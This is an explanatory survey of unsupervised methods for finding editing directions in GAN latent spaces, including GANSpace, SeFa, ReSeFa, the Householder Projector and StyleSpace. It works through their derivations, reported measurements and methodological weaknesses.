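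Some edits worked only on certain faces. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but did almost nothing to a child's face. The "makeup" and "lipstick" edits worked on women and had little or no effect on men. When the researchers combined an edit for masculinity with one for age, they could make every combination except a masculine child.

We learn more about the generator from these failures than from a mixed component. The second face component mixes rotation with gender, but applying it to fewer layers largely separates the two, so the generator can turn a head without changing the person's gender. The mixture came from PCA, which isn't designed to find axes that match human concepts. The wrinkle edit, by contrast, adds the same numbers at the same layer but ages one face and not another, so the later layers must draw the same change differently depending on the rest of the code.

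The link to the training data is plausible, but Härkönen and colleagues did not count how many photographs show sports cars on open roads or men wearing lipstick. Other work also suggests such a link. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, found that GANs reproduce biases in their training data, such as centred objects. They suggest that a generator trained on more varied pictures can be pushed further from the images it normally produces. According to *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, BigGAN puts small dogs almost anywhere in a picture but tends to centre large ones. A direct test would be to add photographs of family cars on open roads, retrain the generator and check whether the background still changes.

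### Doubts about the components

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper by Härkönen and colleagues and published its four reviews. One reviewer recommended rejection, mainly because the experiments did not show that PCA was necessary. Restricting an edit to a few layers makes it cleaner, and this might work equally well with random directions or with the axes of W, each of which changes one number of w. The paper never compared its components with other directions limited to the same layers. After the authors replied, the reviewer wrote that they had ignored this point. Another reviewer, who had not raised the problem at first, was no longer convinced that the components were meaningful but still leaned towards acceptance because of the layer-wise edits.

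We can't tell how much of the success in the table of face edits comes from PCA and how much comes from editing only a few of StyleGAN's layers. An experiment with the same two-by-two design would separate the two effects by having people rate components and random directions in W, each applied to all layers and to the same few layers.

The first reviewer also disputed the claim that the axes of Z are equivalent to random directions. Härkönen and colleagues had argued this because z has the same spread in every direction, but the network could still use each number in z differently. The ratings that Voynov and Babenko collected support the reviewer for BigGAN, but in their other three generators the axes did no better than random directions. The results may disagree because Härkönen and colleagues used BigGAN-deep, which, unlike BigGAN, doesn't give each layer its own part of z.

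Another objection is that people choose the edits by hand. With 18 layers, there are 171 possible ranges of neighbouring layers, so 512 components give 87,552 possible edits. A user who looks through enough of them will probably find one that resembles "glasses". One reviewer called the process manual and subjective, and asked how many candidates the researchers had considered before finding each match for a supervised edit. The comparison with supervised methods can therefore show that GANSpace contains similar edits, but it doesn't measure how often a component is useful. Even the chosen edits tended to be slightly more entangled than the supervised ones.

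Variance is also a poor measure of how useful a direction is. GANSpace's sliders are marked in standard deviations, and the first ten or so components give realistic faces only between about −2 and 2. The edit for face roundness can work from −20 to 20, even though its component ranks only 38th by variance. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce a code 20 standard deviations from the average, so the generator can draw far more variation along this component than its variance suggests.

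Finally, almost all the paper's evidence is pictures. *[Re] GANSpace*, a reproduction study, reproduced the StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 figures, though not the BigGAN results. Reproducing the figures does not measure how entangled the edits are. The conference accepted Härkönen and colleagues' paper on the grounds that the components are a reasonable choice and work in practice.

Later tests of GANSpace gave mixed results. Khrulkov and colleagues tested ten directions from each of four methods on pictures with known factors. GANSpace had the highest mutual information gap on cars, at 0.143, but on Isaac3D, a collection with nine known factors, it scored 0.190 and SeFa scored 0.448. The test used whole components and skipped choosing layers, the step that makes many GANSpace edits clean. In a comparison of five methods on faces by Ren and colleagues, GANSpace scored lowest, at 0.517. Three others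 scored only slightly higher, between 0.531 and 0.549, and Ren and colleagues' own method, DisCo, scored 0.591.

In *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024), 20 people ranked seven kinds of edit from four methods. GANSpace's head rotation did about as well as the paper's own method, but the paper reports that several other GANSpace directions also changed the person's age.

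*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can use the components as controls. Fifteen university students used eight sliders, one for each of the largest components of a StyleGAN2 generator of wild animals, to try to recreate six target pictures. They found it hard to tell what each slider controlled. Some sliders changed several features at once, some overlapped, and the later ones were harder to interpret. With a second tool, which computes separate components for each neighbourhood of the code, the students reached similar accuracy but needed more time and more steps. Neither tool had named sliders or a choice of layers, so the study tested the components alone, not the edits that Härkönen and colleagues selected.

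### Independent components and tensors

Researchers have tried to get cleaner directions by replacing PCA with other methods, such as independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the positions are as close to statistically independent as possible. These directions don't have to be at right angles, and their order doesn't depend on variance.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace produced good pictures but often changed several attributes at once. With ICA and 100 components, the edits looked less entangled, and new ones appeared for weight, brightness and background. Palaev and colleagues also generated 1,000 faces with StyleGAN2, applied a random edit to each, and calculated the FID between the original and edited pictures:

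| Method | Components | FID, edits of strength up to 3 | FID, edits of strength up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 500 | 25.26 | 33.33 |
| ICA | 20 | 25.48 | 35.16 |
| ICA | 100 | 20.13 | 25.43 |

These figures don't show that ICA is less entangled, because a lower FID could just mean weaker edits. An edit that changed nothing would get a perfect score of 0. The evidence on entanglement comes from looking at examples. On a smaller GAN, ICA made almost no difference to the FID, with PCA scoring 20.41 and ICA scoring 20.44 with 500 components and 20.92 with 1,000.

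In theory, ICA should also offer limited gains in W, because the positions along StyleGAN2's principal components are already nearly independent and close to Gaussian. If the distribution were exactly Gaussian and every component were scaled to the same variance, any rotation of the axes would give independent positions, so ICA could not single out one rotation. In W, it can use only the small departures from a Gaussian.

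*Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) keeps each feature map as a three-dimensional block, called a tensor, and computes separate principal components for its channels, height and width. GANSpace flattens the feature map into one list, which discards the distinction between channels and positions. An early layer of Progressive GAN produces 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, or 8,192 numbers. A full set of components for the flattened list would need 8,192² numbers, or about 67 million, while the three separate sets need 512² + 4² + 4² = 262,176.

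Oldfield and colleagues use channel, height and width components to separate style from geometry. Adding the same amount of a channel component at every grid position can change the hair colour but has no built-in way to move anything. A height component changes all channels together and varies only from row to row, and one made the head nod. A width component turned the head from side to side. Multiplying components from all three sets gave further edits, such as a larger forehead, that the researchers could not find with other methods. As in GANSpace's BigGAN version, a regression maps each edit back to z.

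This is particularly useful for Progressive GAN, because z enters only at the first layer, so GANSpace can't limit an edit to certain layers. In a test on 100 faces, Oldfield and colleagues edited hair colour, nodding and turning, and measured all three with Microsoft's face-analysis service. They adjusted the strength of the edits so that each method changed the target attribute by a similar amount. Their edits changed the other two attributes less than edits from GANSpace, SeFa or Voynov and Babenko's method did, and GANSpace's nodding direction visibly changed the hair colour. But the test covered only three attributes, one from each of their three sets of components, and the researchers picked every direction by hand.

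### Using components to speed up another editor

Components can also be useful without being named. In DragGAN, an image editor, the user marks a point on the picture, such as a dog's nose, and a target position. The program then adjusts the w's of certain layers in small steps until the nose reaches the target. *DragGANSpace* (Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson, 2025) adjusts positions along principal components instead, so it has fewer numbers to change.

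They tested this on a StyleGAN2 dog generator with 64 to 512 components, three learning rates (which set the size of each step) and three random starting points. The table gives the average number of steps when the program could change the first three layers:

| Version | Learning rate 0.002 | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DragGAN | 126 | 17 | 44 |
| 64 components | did not finish in 150 | 40 | 22 |
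| 128 components | did not finish in 150 | 31 | 19 |
| 256 components | did not finish in 150 | 27 | 19 |
| 512 components | did not finish in 150 | 22 | 49 |

In Odendaal and colleagues' experiments, PCA reduced the total time at some learning rates but not at others, so their results don't support their claim that it does so consistently. At a learning rate of 0.1, using 256 components cut the time by 64%. At 0.05, every version with components was slower than ordinary DragGAN, and at 0.002 none of them reached the target. In a fairer comparison, between the fastest settings of each method, components saved 13% of the time with three layers, 40% with six and 49% with twelve. Even this favours components somewhat, because there were four times as many settings with components to choose from.

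The edited pictures also stayed slightly closer to the originals by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. With three layers and a learning rate of 0.1, the score was 0.474 for 256 components and 0.440 for ordinary DragGAN. But the highest scores, up to 0.552, came from runs that never reached the target, so a high SSIM can also result from a failed edit.

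## SeFa: directions computed from the weights

GANSpace runs up to a million random codes through the first part of a generator to find the directions in which its activations vary most. If that part is a single linear layer, the sampling is unnecessary, because the weights already determine how far each direction moves the layer's output. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) uses this fact to compute directions in less than a second per generator. Its method, SeFa (short for semantic factorization), needs no images, labels or training.

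### From weights to directions

If we write the output of Progressive GAN's first layer as one list y of 8,192 numbers, then

y = Az + b,

where A is the layer's weight matrix and b is a fixed offset. Editing z along a direction n gives

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn.

The added term, αAn, does not contain z, so at this layer the edit makes the same change to every picture. SeFa looks for the n that makes this change largest. It considers only vectors of length one, since otherwise a longer n would always win:

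maximise ‖An‖² subject to nᵀn = 1.

With a Lagrange multiplier λ, setting the derivative of nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1) to zero gives

AᵀAn = λn.

The candidates are therefore the eigenvectors of AᵀA. For each one, ‖An‖² equals its eigenvalue λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

For example, let A = [[2, 2], [1, −1]]. Then AᵀA = [[5, 3], [3, 5]], which has eigenvalues 8 and 2. The eigenvector for 8 is (1, 1)/√2, and a step of length one along it changes y by (2.83, 0). The eigenvector for 2 is (1, −1)/√2, and a step of the same length along it changes y by only (0, 1.41).

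### A gap in the derivation

To find k directions, Shen and Zhou maximise the sum ‖An₁‖² + … + ‖Anₖ‖² and require only that each direction has length one, so the same direction can be used more than once. In the example, using (1, 1)/√2 twice scores 8 + 8 = 16, while the two different eigenvectors score 8 + 2 = 10. Shen and Zhou take k different eigenvectors so that the directions are distinguishable, which is sensible but does not follow from the maximisation.

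Requiring the directions to be perpendicular rules out repeats but does not single out the eigenvectors. In two dimensions, every perpendicular pair has a total score of 10, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), which score 5 each. The derivation works if we choose the directions one at a time, each making the largest possible change among those perpendicular to all earlier ones. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* independently reached the same directions by taking the right singular vectors of the weight matrix, which come in this order.

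SeFa's perpendicular directions may not suit every generator. InterFaceGAN's labelled directions for age and gender in Progressive GAN were far from perpendicular. If a generator encodes two attributes along directions that are not perpendicular, SeFa can match at most one of them exactly.

### When SeFa and GANSpace agree

With a linear first layer, GANSpace's procedure for BigGAN, which maps the principal components of y back to Z by regression, gives the same directions as SeFa, apart from their length. Suppose that the entries of z are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, as in a standard bell-shaped distribution. The proof has four steps:

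1. The mean of y is b and its covariance is AAᵀ. Each principal component v therefore satisfies AAᵀv = λv, where λ is the variance along it.
2. A picture's position along v is x = vᵀ(y − b) = vᵀAz.
3. With unlimited samples, the regression gives u = E[xz] / E[x²] = Aᵀv / λ.
4. Multiplying by AᵀA gives AᵀAu = Aᵀ(AAᵀv) / λ = Aᵀv = λu.

So u is an eigenvector of AᵀA with eigenvalue λ. If λ is above zero and no other component has the same variance, u is a multiple of SeFa's direction n. The length of u is 1/√λ, so moving a GANSpace slider by one standard deviation, √λ, adds a vector √λu of length one, which is either n or −n. In the example, the first component of y is (1, 0), with variance 8, and the regression gives u = (0.25, 0.25), which is (1, 1)/√2 divided by √8.

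Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, compared SeFa with GANSpace on DiverGAN, a GAN that makes pictures from written descriptions. They ran GANSpace on 10,000 samples from DiverGAN's first layer and compared the first four directions from each method. The two sets were almost identical, although some directions were reversed, which is expected because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary.

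They explain the agreement differently, treating SeFa as approximately PCA on the rows of A. PCA would first subtract each column's average, which can matter a lot in a small matrix. In the example, this subtraction changes the first direction from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.32, 0.95). The approximation is better for a real layer if the thousands of weights in each column average nearly zero.

Zhang and Schomaker also note that implementations of SeFa usually normalise A. The common code scales each row to length one. Each row of A produces one number in y, whose standard deviation is the row's length, so the scaling gives all the numbers equal variance. SeFa then matches GANSpace applied to standardised activations, and its directions can differ from those in the derivation. In the example, scaling the rows turns AᵀA into the identity matrix, so no direction is better than any other.

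### Directions for chosen layers of StyleGAN

In StyleGAN, SeFa starts from w instead of z, and A is the matrix that converts w into a layer's style numbers. SeFa is no longer equivalent to GANSpace in this case, because GANSpace takes the principal components of w. Those depend only on how w is spread, while SeFa's directions depend only on A. If w varies three times as much along one axis as along another, but the styles respond twice as strongly to the second axis, GANSpace ranks the first axis higher and SeFa ranks the second higher.

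Each StyleGAN layer has its own A. To find directions for a group of layers, Shen and Zhou stack the matrices on top of one another, which adds up the layers' separate contributions:

AᵀA = Σₗ AₗᵀAₗ.

The program then adds the resulting direction to w only at those layers. GANSpace, by contrast, uses the same components for every layer. If the code scales every row to length one, a layer with more channels has more influence on the sum.

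Shen and Zhou divided the layers into three groups. In a car generator, directions for the first two layers mostly rotated the car, those for the next four changed its shape, and those for the remaining layers changed its colour. In a streetscape generator, directions for the three groups changed the viewpoint, the trees and the weather, respectively.

To test whether people could interpret the directions, Shen and Zhou used the top 50 from each group to edit 2,000 pictures per generator. They asked ten people how many directions changed the picture obviously and how many were meaningful. The published table gives pairs of numbers such as 15/36, and its caption defines the first as obvious changes and the second as meaningful ones. The caption appears to have the two the wrong way round. Read literally, it would mean that 21 of the streetscape directions were meaningful but had no obvious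 effect. The first number is never larger than the second, which makes more sense if it counts the meaningful directions among the obvious ones:

| Generator | Bottom layers: meaningful, of obvious | Middle layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anime faces | 12 of 12 | 26 of 26 | 38 of 50 |
| Cats | 14 of 15 | 21 of 28 | 47 of 50 |
| Cars | 10 of 10 | 16 of 22 | 22 of 34 |
| Churches | 15 of 15 | 18 of 26 | 48 of 50 |
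| Streetscapes | 9 of 9 | 12 of 18 | 15 of 36 |

On this reading, only 61 of the 250 bottom-layer directions obviously changed the picture, but people found 60 of those 61 meaningful. In the top layers, 220 obviously changed it and 170 were meaningful. The study did not include random directions for the same layers, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from SeFa and how much from editing a few layers at a time. This is also the main doubt about GANSpace.

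### Comparisons with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace

SeFa's clearest advantage is speed. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* reports that GANSpace took 14 hours on BigGAN-deep and Voynov and Babenko's method took 10 hours, while computing the singular vectors took a fraction of a second. Härkönen and colleagues reported a much shorter time for GANSpace, but it is still thousands of times slower than computing the singular vectors.

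To measure the edits, Shen and Zhou generated 2,000 faces with Progressive GAN, moved them along each direction, and used a trained attribute predictor to score the change. They did the same for InterFaceGAN's directions. The table gives the change in the intended attribute, followed by the largest change in any of the other four:

| Intended attribute | InterFaceGAN | Largest side effect | SeFa | Largest side effect |
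|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | age, −0.09 | 0.51 | gender, −0.11 |
| Gender | 0.59 | age, 0.20 | 0.55 | age, 0.46 |
| Age | 0.50 | gender, 0.35 | 0.34 | gender, −0.25 |
| Glasses | 0.24 | gender, 0.37 | 0.09 | gender, 0.55 |
| Smile | 0.60 | gender, −0.07 | 0.42 | glasses, −0.16 |

SeFa did almost as well as the labelled method on pose. Its gender direction was nearly as strong as the labelled one but aged the face much more. A person had to choose which SeFa direction to compare with each label, so these scores are for selected directions, not typical ones.

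SeFa can also control attributes that have no available predictor. Shen and Zhou found directions for brightness, hair colour and several hairstyles, including straight and wavy hair with a fringe. InterFaceGAN handles binary attributes, so it would need a separate label for each hairstyle.

On StyleGAN faces, Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with GANSpace:

| Method | FID | Change in intended attribute | Preferred by users |
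|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 7.43 | 0.33 | 41% |
| SeFa | 7.36 | 0.38 | 59% |

The FID scores are too close to favour either method, and Shen and Zhou attribute them mostly to the generator, which was the same for both. The users compared 2,000 pairs of edits and chose the edit in each pair that changed a given attribute more adequately. The results are moderate evidence for SeFa, but a method could do better on both measures other than FID just by making stronger edits. In the example pictures, SeFa's pose edit preserved the person's identity and skin colour better.

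### The missing glasses

SeFa did not find a direction for glasses in Progressive GAN. Shen and Zhou write that age and glasses correspond to the same direction because the two go together in the training photographs. But in their published scores, the row for glasses is identical to the row for gender in all five columns and differs from the row for age. They seem to have used the gender direction for glasses, and either the text or the table contains a mistake.

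The gender direction raised the glasses score by 0.09, but the age direction raised it by 0.10 and the smile direction lowered it by 0.16. Moving backwards along the smile direction might therefore have added glasses more effectively than the gender direction did, while also removing the smile.

Shen and Zhou's other explanation is that adding glasses is not a large variation, so a method that looks for the largest changes ranks it low. This is plausible because the ranking measures changes in 8,192 activations, not how noticeable the result is to a person. But the generator is probably also part of the problem. Progressive GAN rarely generates glasses, and even InterFaceGAN's direction for glasses changed gender more than it changed glasses. In StyleGAN, SeFa found a direction for glasses, which Shen and Zhou used to remove glasses from inverted real photographs.

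### Does a large change after one layer matter in the picture?

SeFa assumes that a direction with a large effect on the first layer's output also has a meaningful effect on the picture. Shen and Zhou argue that the first layer filters out unimportant directions. This is certainly true in the extreme case where An = 0 in Progressive GAN, because the edit leaves y unchanged and so can't change the picture.

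But a large change in y does not always change the picture much, because later layers can shrink large changes and amplify small ones. Suppose the remaining layers in the worked example multiply the first number in y by 0.1 and the second by 10. A step along SeFa's first direction then changes the picture by only 0.28, while a step along its second direction changes it by 14. A more realistic example is StyleGAN2, which rescales its convolution weights after applying the styles. Doubling every scale in a layer therefore changes the style numbers a lot but barely changes the layer's output.

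There is good evidence that the first layer controls the layout of the picture. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* also computes directions for a movement that the user chooses, such as shifting the picture sideways. Let P be the matrix that makes this movement on BigGAN's first 4 × 4 grid. We want a direction q for which

A(z + q) + b ≈ P(Az + b).

The average z is zero, so the best fixed q is the one that brings Aq as close as possible to (P − I)b. Least squares gives

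q = (AᵀD²A)⁻¹AᵀD²(P − I)b,

where D is a diagonal matrix that leaves out cells with no source, such as the left-hand column after a shift to the right. Moving the grid by one cell should move the picture by a quarter of its width. An object detector confirmed that the directions for shifting and zooming worked about as well as those that Jahanian and colleagues had trained through the whole generator.

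The evidence that the largest changes are also the cleanest is weaker. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* compares the singular vectors in BigGAN with five random directions. One random direction changed the rotation, zoom and background together, whereas each singular vector shown had one main effect. However, the paper shows only singular vectors that had the same effect in every class, and their effects were judged by eye. Shen and Zhou's user study also found that most of the top 50 directions for the bottom layers had no obvious effect. If the directions with no obvious effect were mainly lower-ranked, the eigenvalues would still be a useful guide.

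Long edits have further side effects. Adding a large multiple of n makes z much longer than the vectors the generator was trained on, and the picture eventually breaks down. Moving z around a circle keeps its length constant, but also shrinks its components along all the other directions. When *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* used such a circle to zoom in on a dog, the dog also moved to the centre. A smaller circle avoids this by changing z only along the zoom direction and the weakest direction of all. For Labradors, it reduced the average sideways shift to 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for three other kinds of path, though the zoom was slightly weaker.

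### Confining an edit to one region

SeFa's directions can change the whole picture. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, introduced ReSeFa, which looks for directions that change a chosen region and leave the rest alone. It uses the generator's Jacobian J, the matrix of how much each pixel changes for a small change in each number of the latent code. Since J covers the whole generator, ReSeFa does not rely on the first layer alone. The procedure is:

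1. Generate one picture and compute J.
2. Draw a rough box, for example around the mouth. Put the rows of J for pixels inside the box into J_f and the remaining rows into J_b.
3. Find the directions n with the largest ratio of squared change inside the box to squared change outside it:

R(n) = (nᵀJ_fᵀJ_f n) / (nᵀJ_bᵀJ_b n).

This ratio is a generalised Rayleigh quotient. Setting its derivative to zero gives

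J_fᵀJ_f n = λJ_bᵀJ_b n,

where λ is the value of the ratio. Suppose one direction has a squared change of 9 inside the box and 9 outside, while another has 4 inside and 1 outside. Maximising only the change to the mouth would select the first direction. ReSeFa selects the second, because its ratio is 4 instead of 1.

The ratio becomes unstable if some direction changes almost nothing outside the box. Zhu and colleagues therefore add aI to J_bᵀJ_b, where a is 0.001 times the sum of its eigenvalues. The 0.001 is a tuning setting that can affect the ranking, although they describe the method as free of such settings. For a code of 512 numbers, a is about half the average eigenvalue. Adding aI favours directions with a strong effect on the region over weaker ones with a slightly better ratio.

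A box around the mouth on one StyleGAN2 face produced one direction that closed the mouth and another that added lipstick, and both worked on the other faces shown. Boxes in other pictures gave controls for car wheels, church windows and birds' beaks. Zhu and colleagues compared four face edits with edits from StyleSpace and from LowRankGAN, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. In the table, the pixel change outside the region is a mean squared error multiplied by 10,000, and identity is the similarity between the original and edited faces according to a face-recognition network:

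| Edit | Outside change: StyleSpace | LowRankGAN | ReSeFa | Identity: StyleSpace | LowRankGAN | ReSeFa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close eyes | 2.31 | 5.61 | 2.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Close mouth | 2.43 | 4.96 | 2.11 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Add lipstick | 0.63 | 8.44 | 1.53 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Enlarge nose | 0.98 | 5.52 | 1.64 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

ReSeFa preserved identity best in all four edits, but StyleSpace changed the rest of the picture less in three of them. StyleSpace's advantage may come partly from weaker edits, since it also changed the eye region only slightly when Zhu and colleagues gradually increased the strength. Finding the directions took 0.5 seconds with ReSeFa, 10 seconds with StyleSpace and 393 seconds with LowRankGAN.

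ReSeFa can't isolate one eye of a pair, a single nostril or a single tooth. It also struggles to find the direction for turning the head, even with a large box. This is understandable, because turning a head changes pixels both inside and outside almost any box.

### Making the directions equally strong

*Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different weakness. The singular values of A (the square roots of SeFa's eigenvalues) fall steeply in a typical StyleGAN layer, so Song and colleagues argue that the first few directions each carry several attributes. Making all the singular values equal would not be enough, because it would spread the variation over 512 or more directions, each with too little effect to notice.

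Their solution is to replace A in each chosen layer with

A = USVᵀ,

where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one, and S has ten ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The layer then responds to w along only ten directions, all equally strongly. To keep U and V valid during training, the method builds each of them from a series of reflections,

H = I − 2hhᵀ / ‖h‖².

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so a product of reflections does too, and training can adjust the vectors h freely.

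Unlike SeFa, this method changes the generator. Song and colleagues start U and V from the trained weights and then train the whole GAN for another 1% of the original number of steps, which took an hour and a half for faces on four graphics processors. Afterwards, they edited 2,000 faces and measured how strongly each edit correlated with pose, age, gender, glasses, smile and the person's identity. The table gives the intended attribute's share of the total correlation:

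| Intended attribute | SeFa | Householder Projector |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Age | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Gender | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Glasses | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Smile | 0.61 | 0.95 |

SeFa's age direction was more strongly related to identity (0.43) than to age. These shares are good evidence that the new directions are cleaner, because weakening all of an edit's effects equally would not improve them.

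Perpendicular columns do not mathematically guarantee disentangled directions, although Song and colleagues write that they do. When all ten singular values are equal, every unit vector in the span of the ten directions is an eigenvector of AᵀA with eigenvalue 1. Rotating the ten columns of U and V together leaves A, and therefore every picture, unchanged, so training does not favor axes that match human attributes over any rotation of them. The good results may come partly from the starting values, since these were based on the singular vectors of the trained generator.

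Other measurements are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues measured how much the image changes perceptually after a small step along each method's directions, and treated a lower score as a sign of a smoother, less entangled space. On StyleGAN2 faces, SeFa scored 0.227 and their own method scored 0.141. But weaker directions also lower this score, and their method fixes the strength of its directions in advance.

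A similar score for steps between random codes fell from 1,580 to 966. Two other methods that Song and colleagues trained for the same number of extra training steps scored 988 and 993, so most of that improvement does not depend on the Householder design. FID improved for StyleGAN2 faces and churches but worsened slightly for cats. It also worsened for all three generators based on StyleGAN3, rising from 2.54 to 4.17 for pictures of people. Song and colleagues suspect that their smaller training batches are the cause.

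## StyleSpace: single channels that control one attribute

SeFa computes directions in W from the matrices that convert w into style numbers. A step along one of these directions still changes many style numbers, because each one depends on all of w. Wu and colleagues bypass w and change the style numbers directly, usually one at a time. Each style number scales a single channel's feature map, so this is the narrowest control that StyleGAN2's codes offer. They wanted to learn how well the generator already separates attributes by channel, and how to find the channels that control a given attribute with few or no labels.

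### Scoring how entangled a code is

*StyleSpace Analysis* compares S with Z and W using three scores from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018). The method trains one predictor per attribute to estimate that attribute from a code. The predictor for attribute j also gives the importance Rᵢⱼ of the code's i-th number.

Disentanglement is high if each number matters for only one attribute. With K attributes, let Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ be the share of number i's importance that goes to attribute j. Then

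Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

Dᵢ is 1 if one attribute gets the whole share and 0 if all attributes get equal shares. The overall score is the average of Dᵢ, weighted by each number's total importance.

Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one number in the code. The formula is the same, except that the shares are taken over the code's N numbers and the logarithm has base N. Informativeness is how well the predictors perform, which Wu and colleagues measure as the share of faces the predictors classify correctly.

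Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, recorded z, w and s for each, and scored the faces with 40 classifiers trained on CelebA attributes. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. For each attribute, they used the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest, half for training the predictors and half for testing. The last two columns of the table convert the scores into equivalent counts, K^(1−D) and N^(1−C), assuming that the scores for S cover all 9,088 numbers:

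| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Attributes per number | Numbers per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 10.7 | 138 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 4.9 | 15 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

A typical number in S is therefore about as specialized as one that matters equally for two or three attributes, compared with five in W and eleven in Z.

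The generator computes w from z and s from w, so z determines everything that the other two codes contain. Z still scores low on informativeness because the predictors couldn't extract the information as well from z. Eastwood and Williams point out that this score depends on how powerful the predictors are.

The completeness scores slightly favour S because it is longer. If an attribute depends equally on 15 numbers, completeness is 0.57 for a code of 512 numbers but 0.70 for one of 9,088. A second comparison, with W+, avoids this problem because W+ is about as long as S, at 9,216 numbers. Wu and colleagues gave each of the 18 layers its own random w, which made the faces slightly less natural and left 25 usable attributes. W+ scored 0.54, 0.64 and 0.94, and S scored 0.63, 0.81 and 0.98.

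Eastwood and Williams designed the scores for synthetic pictures whose true factors are known. Wu and colleagues had to use the outputs of classifiers instead, for attributes that overlap. A channel that controls only lipstick would also help predict gender, which lowers its disentanglement score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the formula itself, because a latent dimension that reflects one factor well and all the others slightly can get a low score. Researchers still use these scores, for example in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which tests how well interpretability methods separate known concepts.

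### Why W can't change one channel

W scores lower even though the style numbers are a simple function of w:

s = Aw + b,

where A has 9,088 rows and 512 columns. To change one style number and leave the rest alone, we would need a change Δw for which AΔw is zero in 9,087 places. There are only 512 numbers to adjust, so in general the only Δw that meets even 512 of these conditions is zero, which changes nothing.

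A small example shows how close an edit in W can come to changing a single style. Suppose w has two numbers and the styles are s = (w₁, w₂, w₁ + w₂). We want to raise the first style by 1 and keep the other two fixed. Keeping the second fixed means w₂ can't change, and keeping the third fixed then means w₁ can't change either, so no edit in W does this exactly. The closest possible change in the styles, by least squares, is (⅔, −⅓, ⅓), which raises the first style by two thirds of the intended amount and also changes the other two.

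Averaged over all channels, the fraction achieved always equals the number of independent directions in w divided by the number of channels. This is 2/3 here and at most 512/9,088, or 5.6%, for the full generator. So the edit in W that comes closest to a single-channel edit usually misses most of the intended change.

W+ is less restricted, because each layer has its own w. Many layers have 512 style numbers for their feature maps, and if the layer's matrix is invertible, some change to its w alters only one of those numbers. In some layers the same w also feeds a colour layer, so the colours may change too. W+ and S can therefore describe many of the same edits, but with different axes. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of how much the axes matter. If a code mixes the true factors evenly, its disentanglement is 0, even though a linear predictor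 can recover the factors perfectly.

Dissection left open whether single channels are better building blocks than combinations of channels. The comparison with W+ provides some evidence that they are, because the axes of S line up with facial attributes better than those of W+ do. Wu and colleagues did not test other combinations of channels, which might do better still.

### Finding channels that act on one region

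Wu and colleagues describe two ways to search S. The first looks for channels that affect one part of the picture, such as the mouth, and needs a segmentation network but no attribute labels:

1. Generate a picture and compute its gradient with respect to one style number, which shows how much each place in the picture responds to a small change. Reduce the result to a grid of 32 × 32 cells.
2. Use the segmentation network to label each cell as hair, mouth, clothes and so on.
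3. For each region M, mark the cells with the strongest gradients, choosing as many cells as M has.
4. Calculate the overlap coefficient, OC = (marked cells inside M) / |M|², where |M| is the number of cells in the region.
5. Repeat for 1,000 pictures. Keep the channel if the same region has the highest coefficient in most of them, and the runner-up wins at most half as often.

Squaring |M| corrects for chance. If the marked cells were scattered at random, the expected coefficient would be 1/1,024 for a region of any size. Suppose a channel overlaps 12 of 20 mouth cells and 150 of 200 hair cells. As a plain fraction, the overlap is higher for hair (75%) than for the mouth (60%). But the coefficient is 0.030 for the mouth, about 31 times the chance level, and 0.00375 for hair, about 4 times the chance level.

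The correction can also favor small regions too much. A channel that acts only on hair can't score above 1/200 = 0.005 for a hair region of this size, while overlapping three of the 20 mouth cells gives a mouth score of 0.0075. A channel that mainly affects hair could therefore count as a mouth channel. Requiring the same region to score highest in most pictures removes occasional errors but not consistent ones.

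The share of channels that passed varied widely between generators:

| StyleGAN2 trained on | Channels tested | Channels that act on one region | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | beds, paintings |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers. The 3,040 style numbers for the colour layers did not pass the test. Changing them altered colours over large areas without changing shapes.

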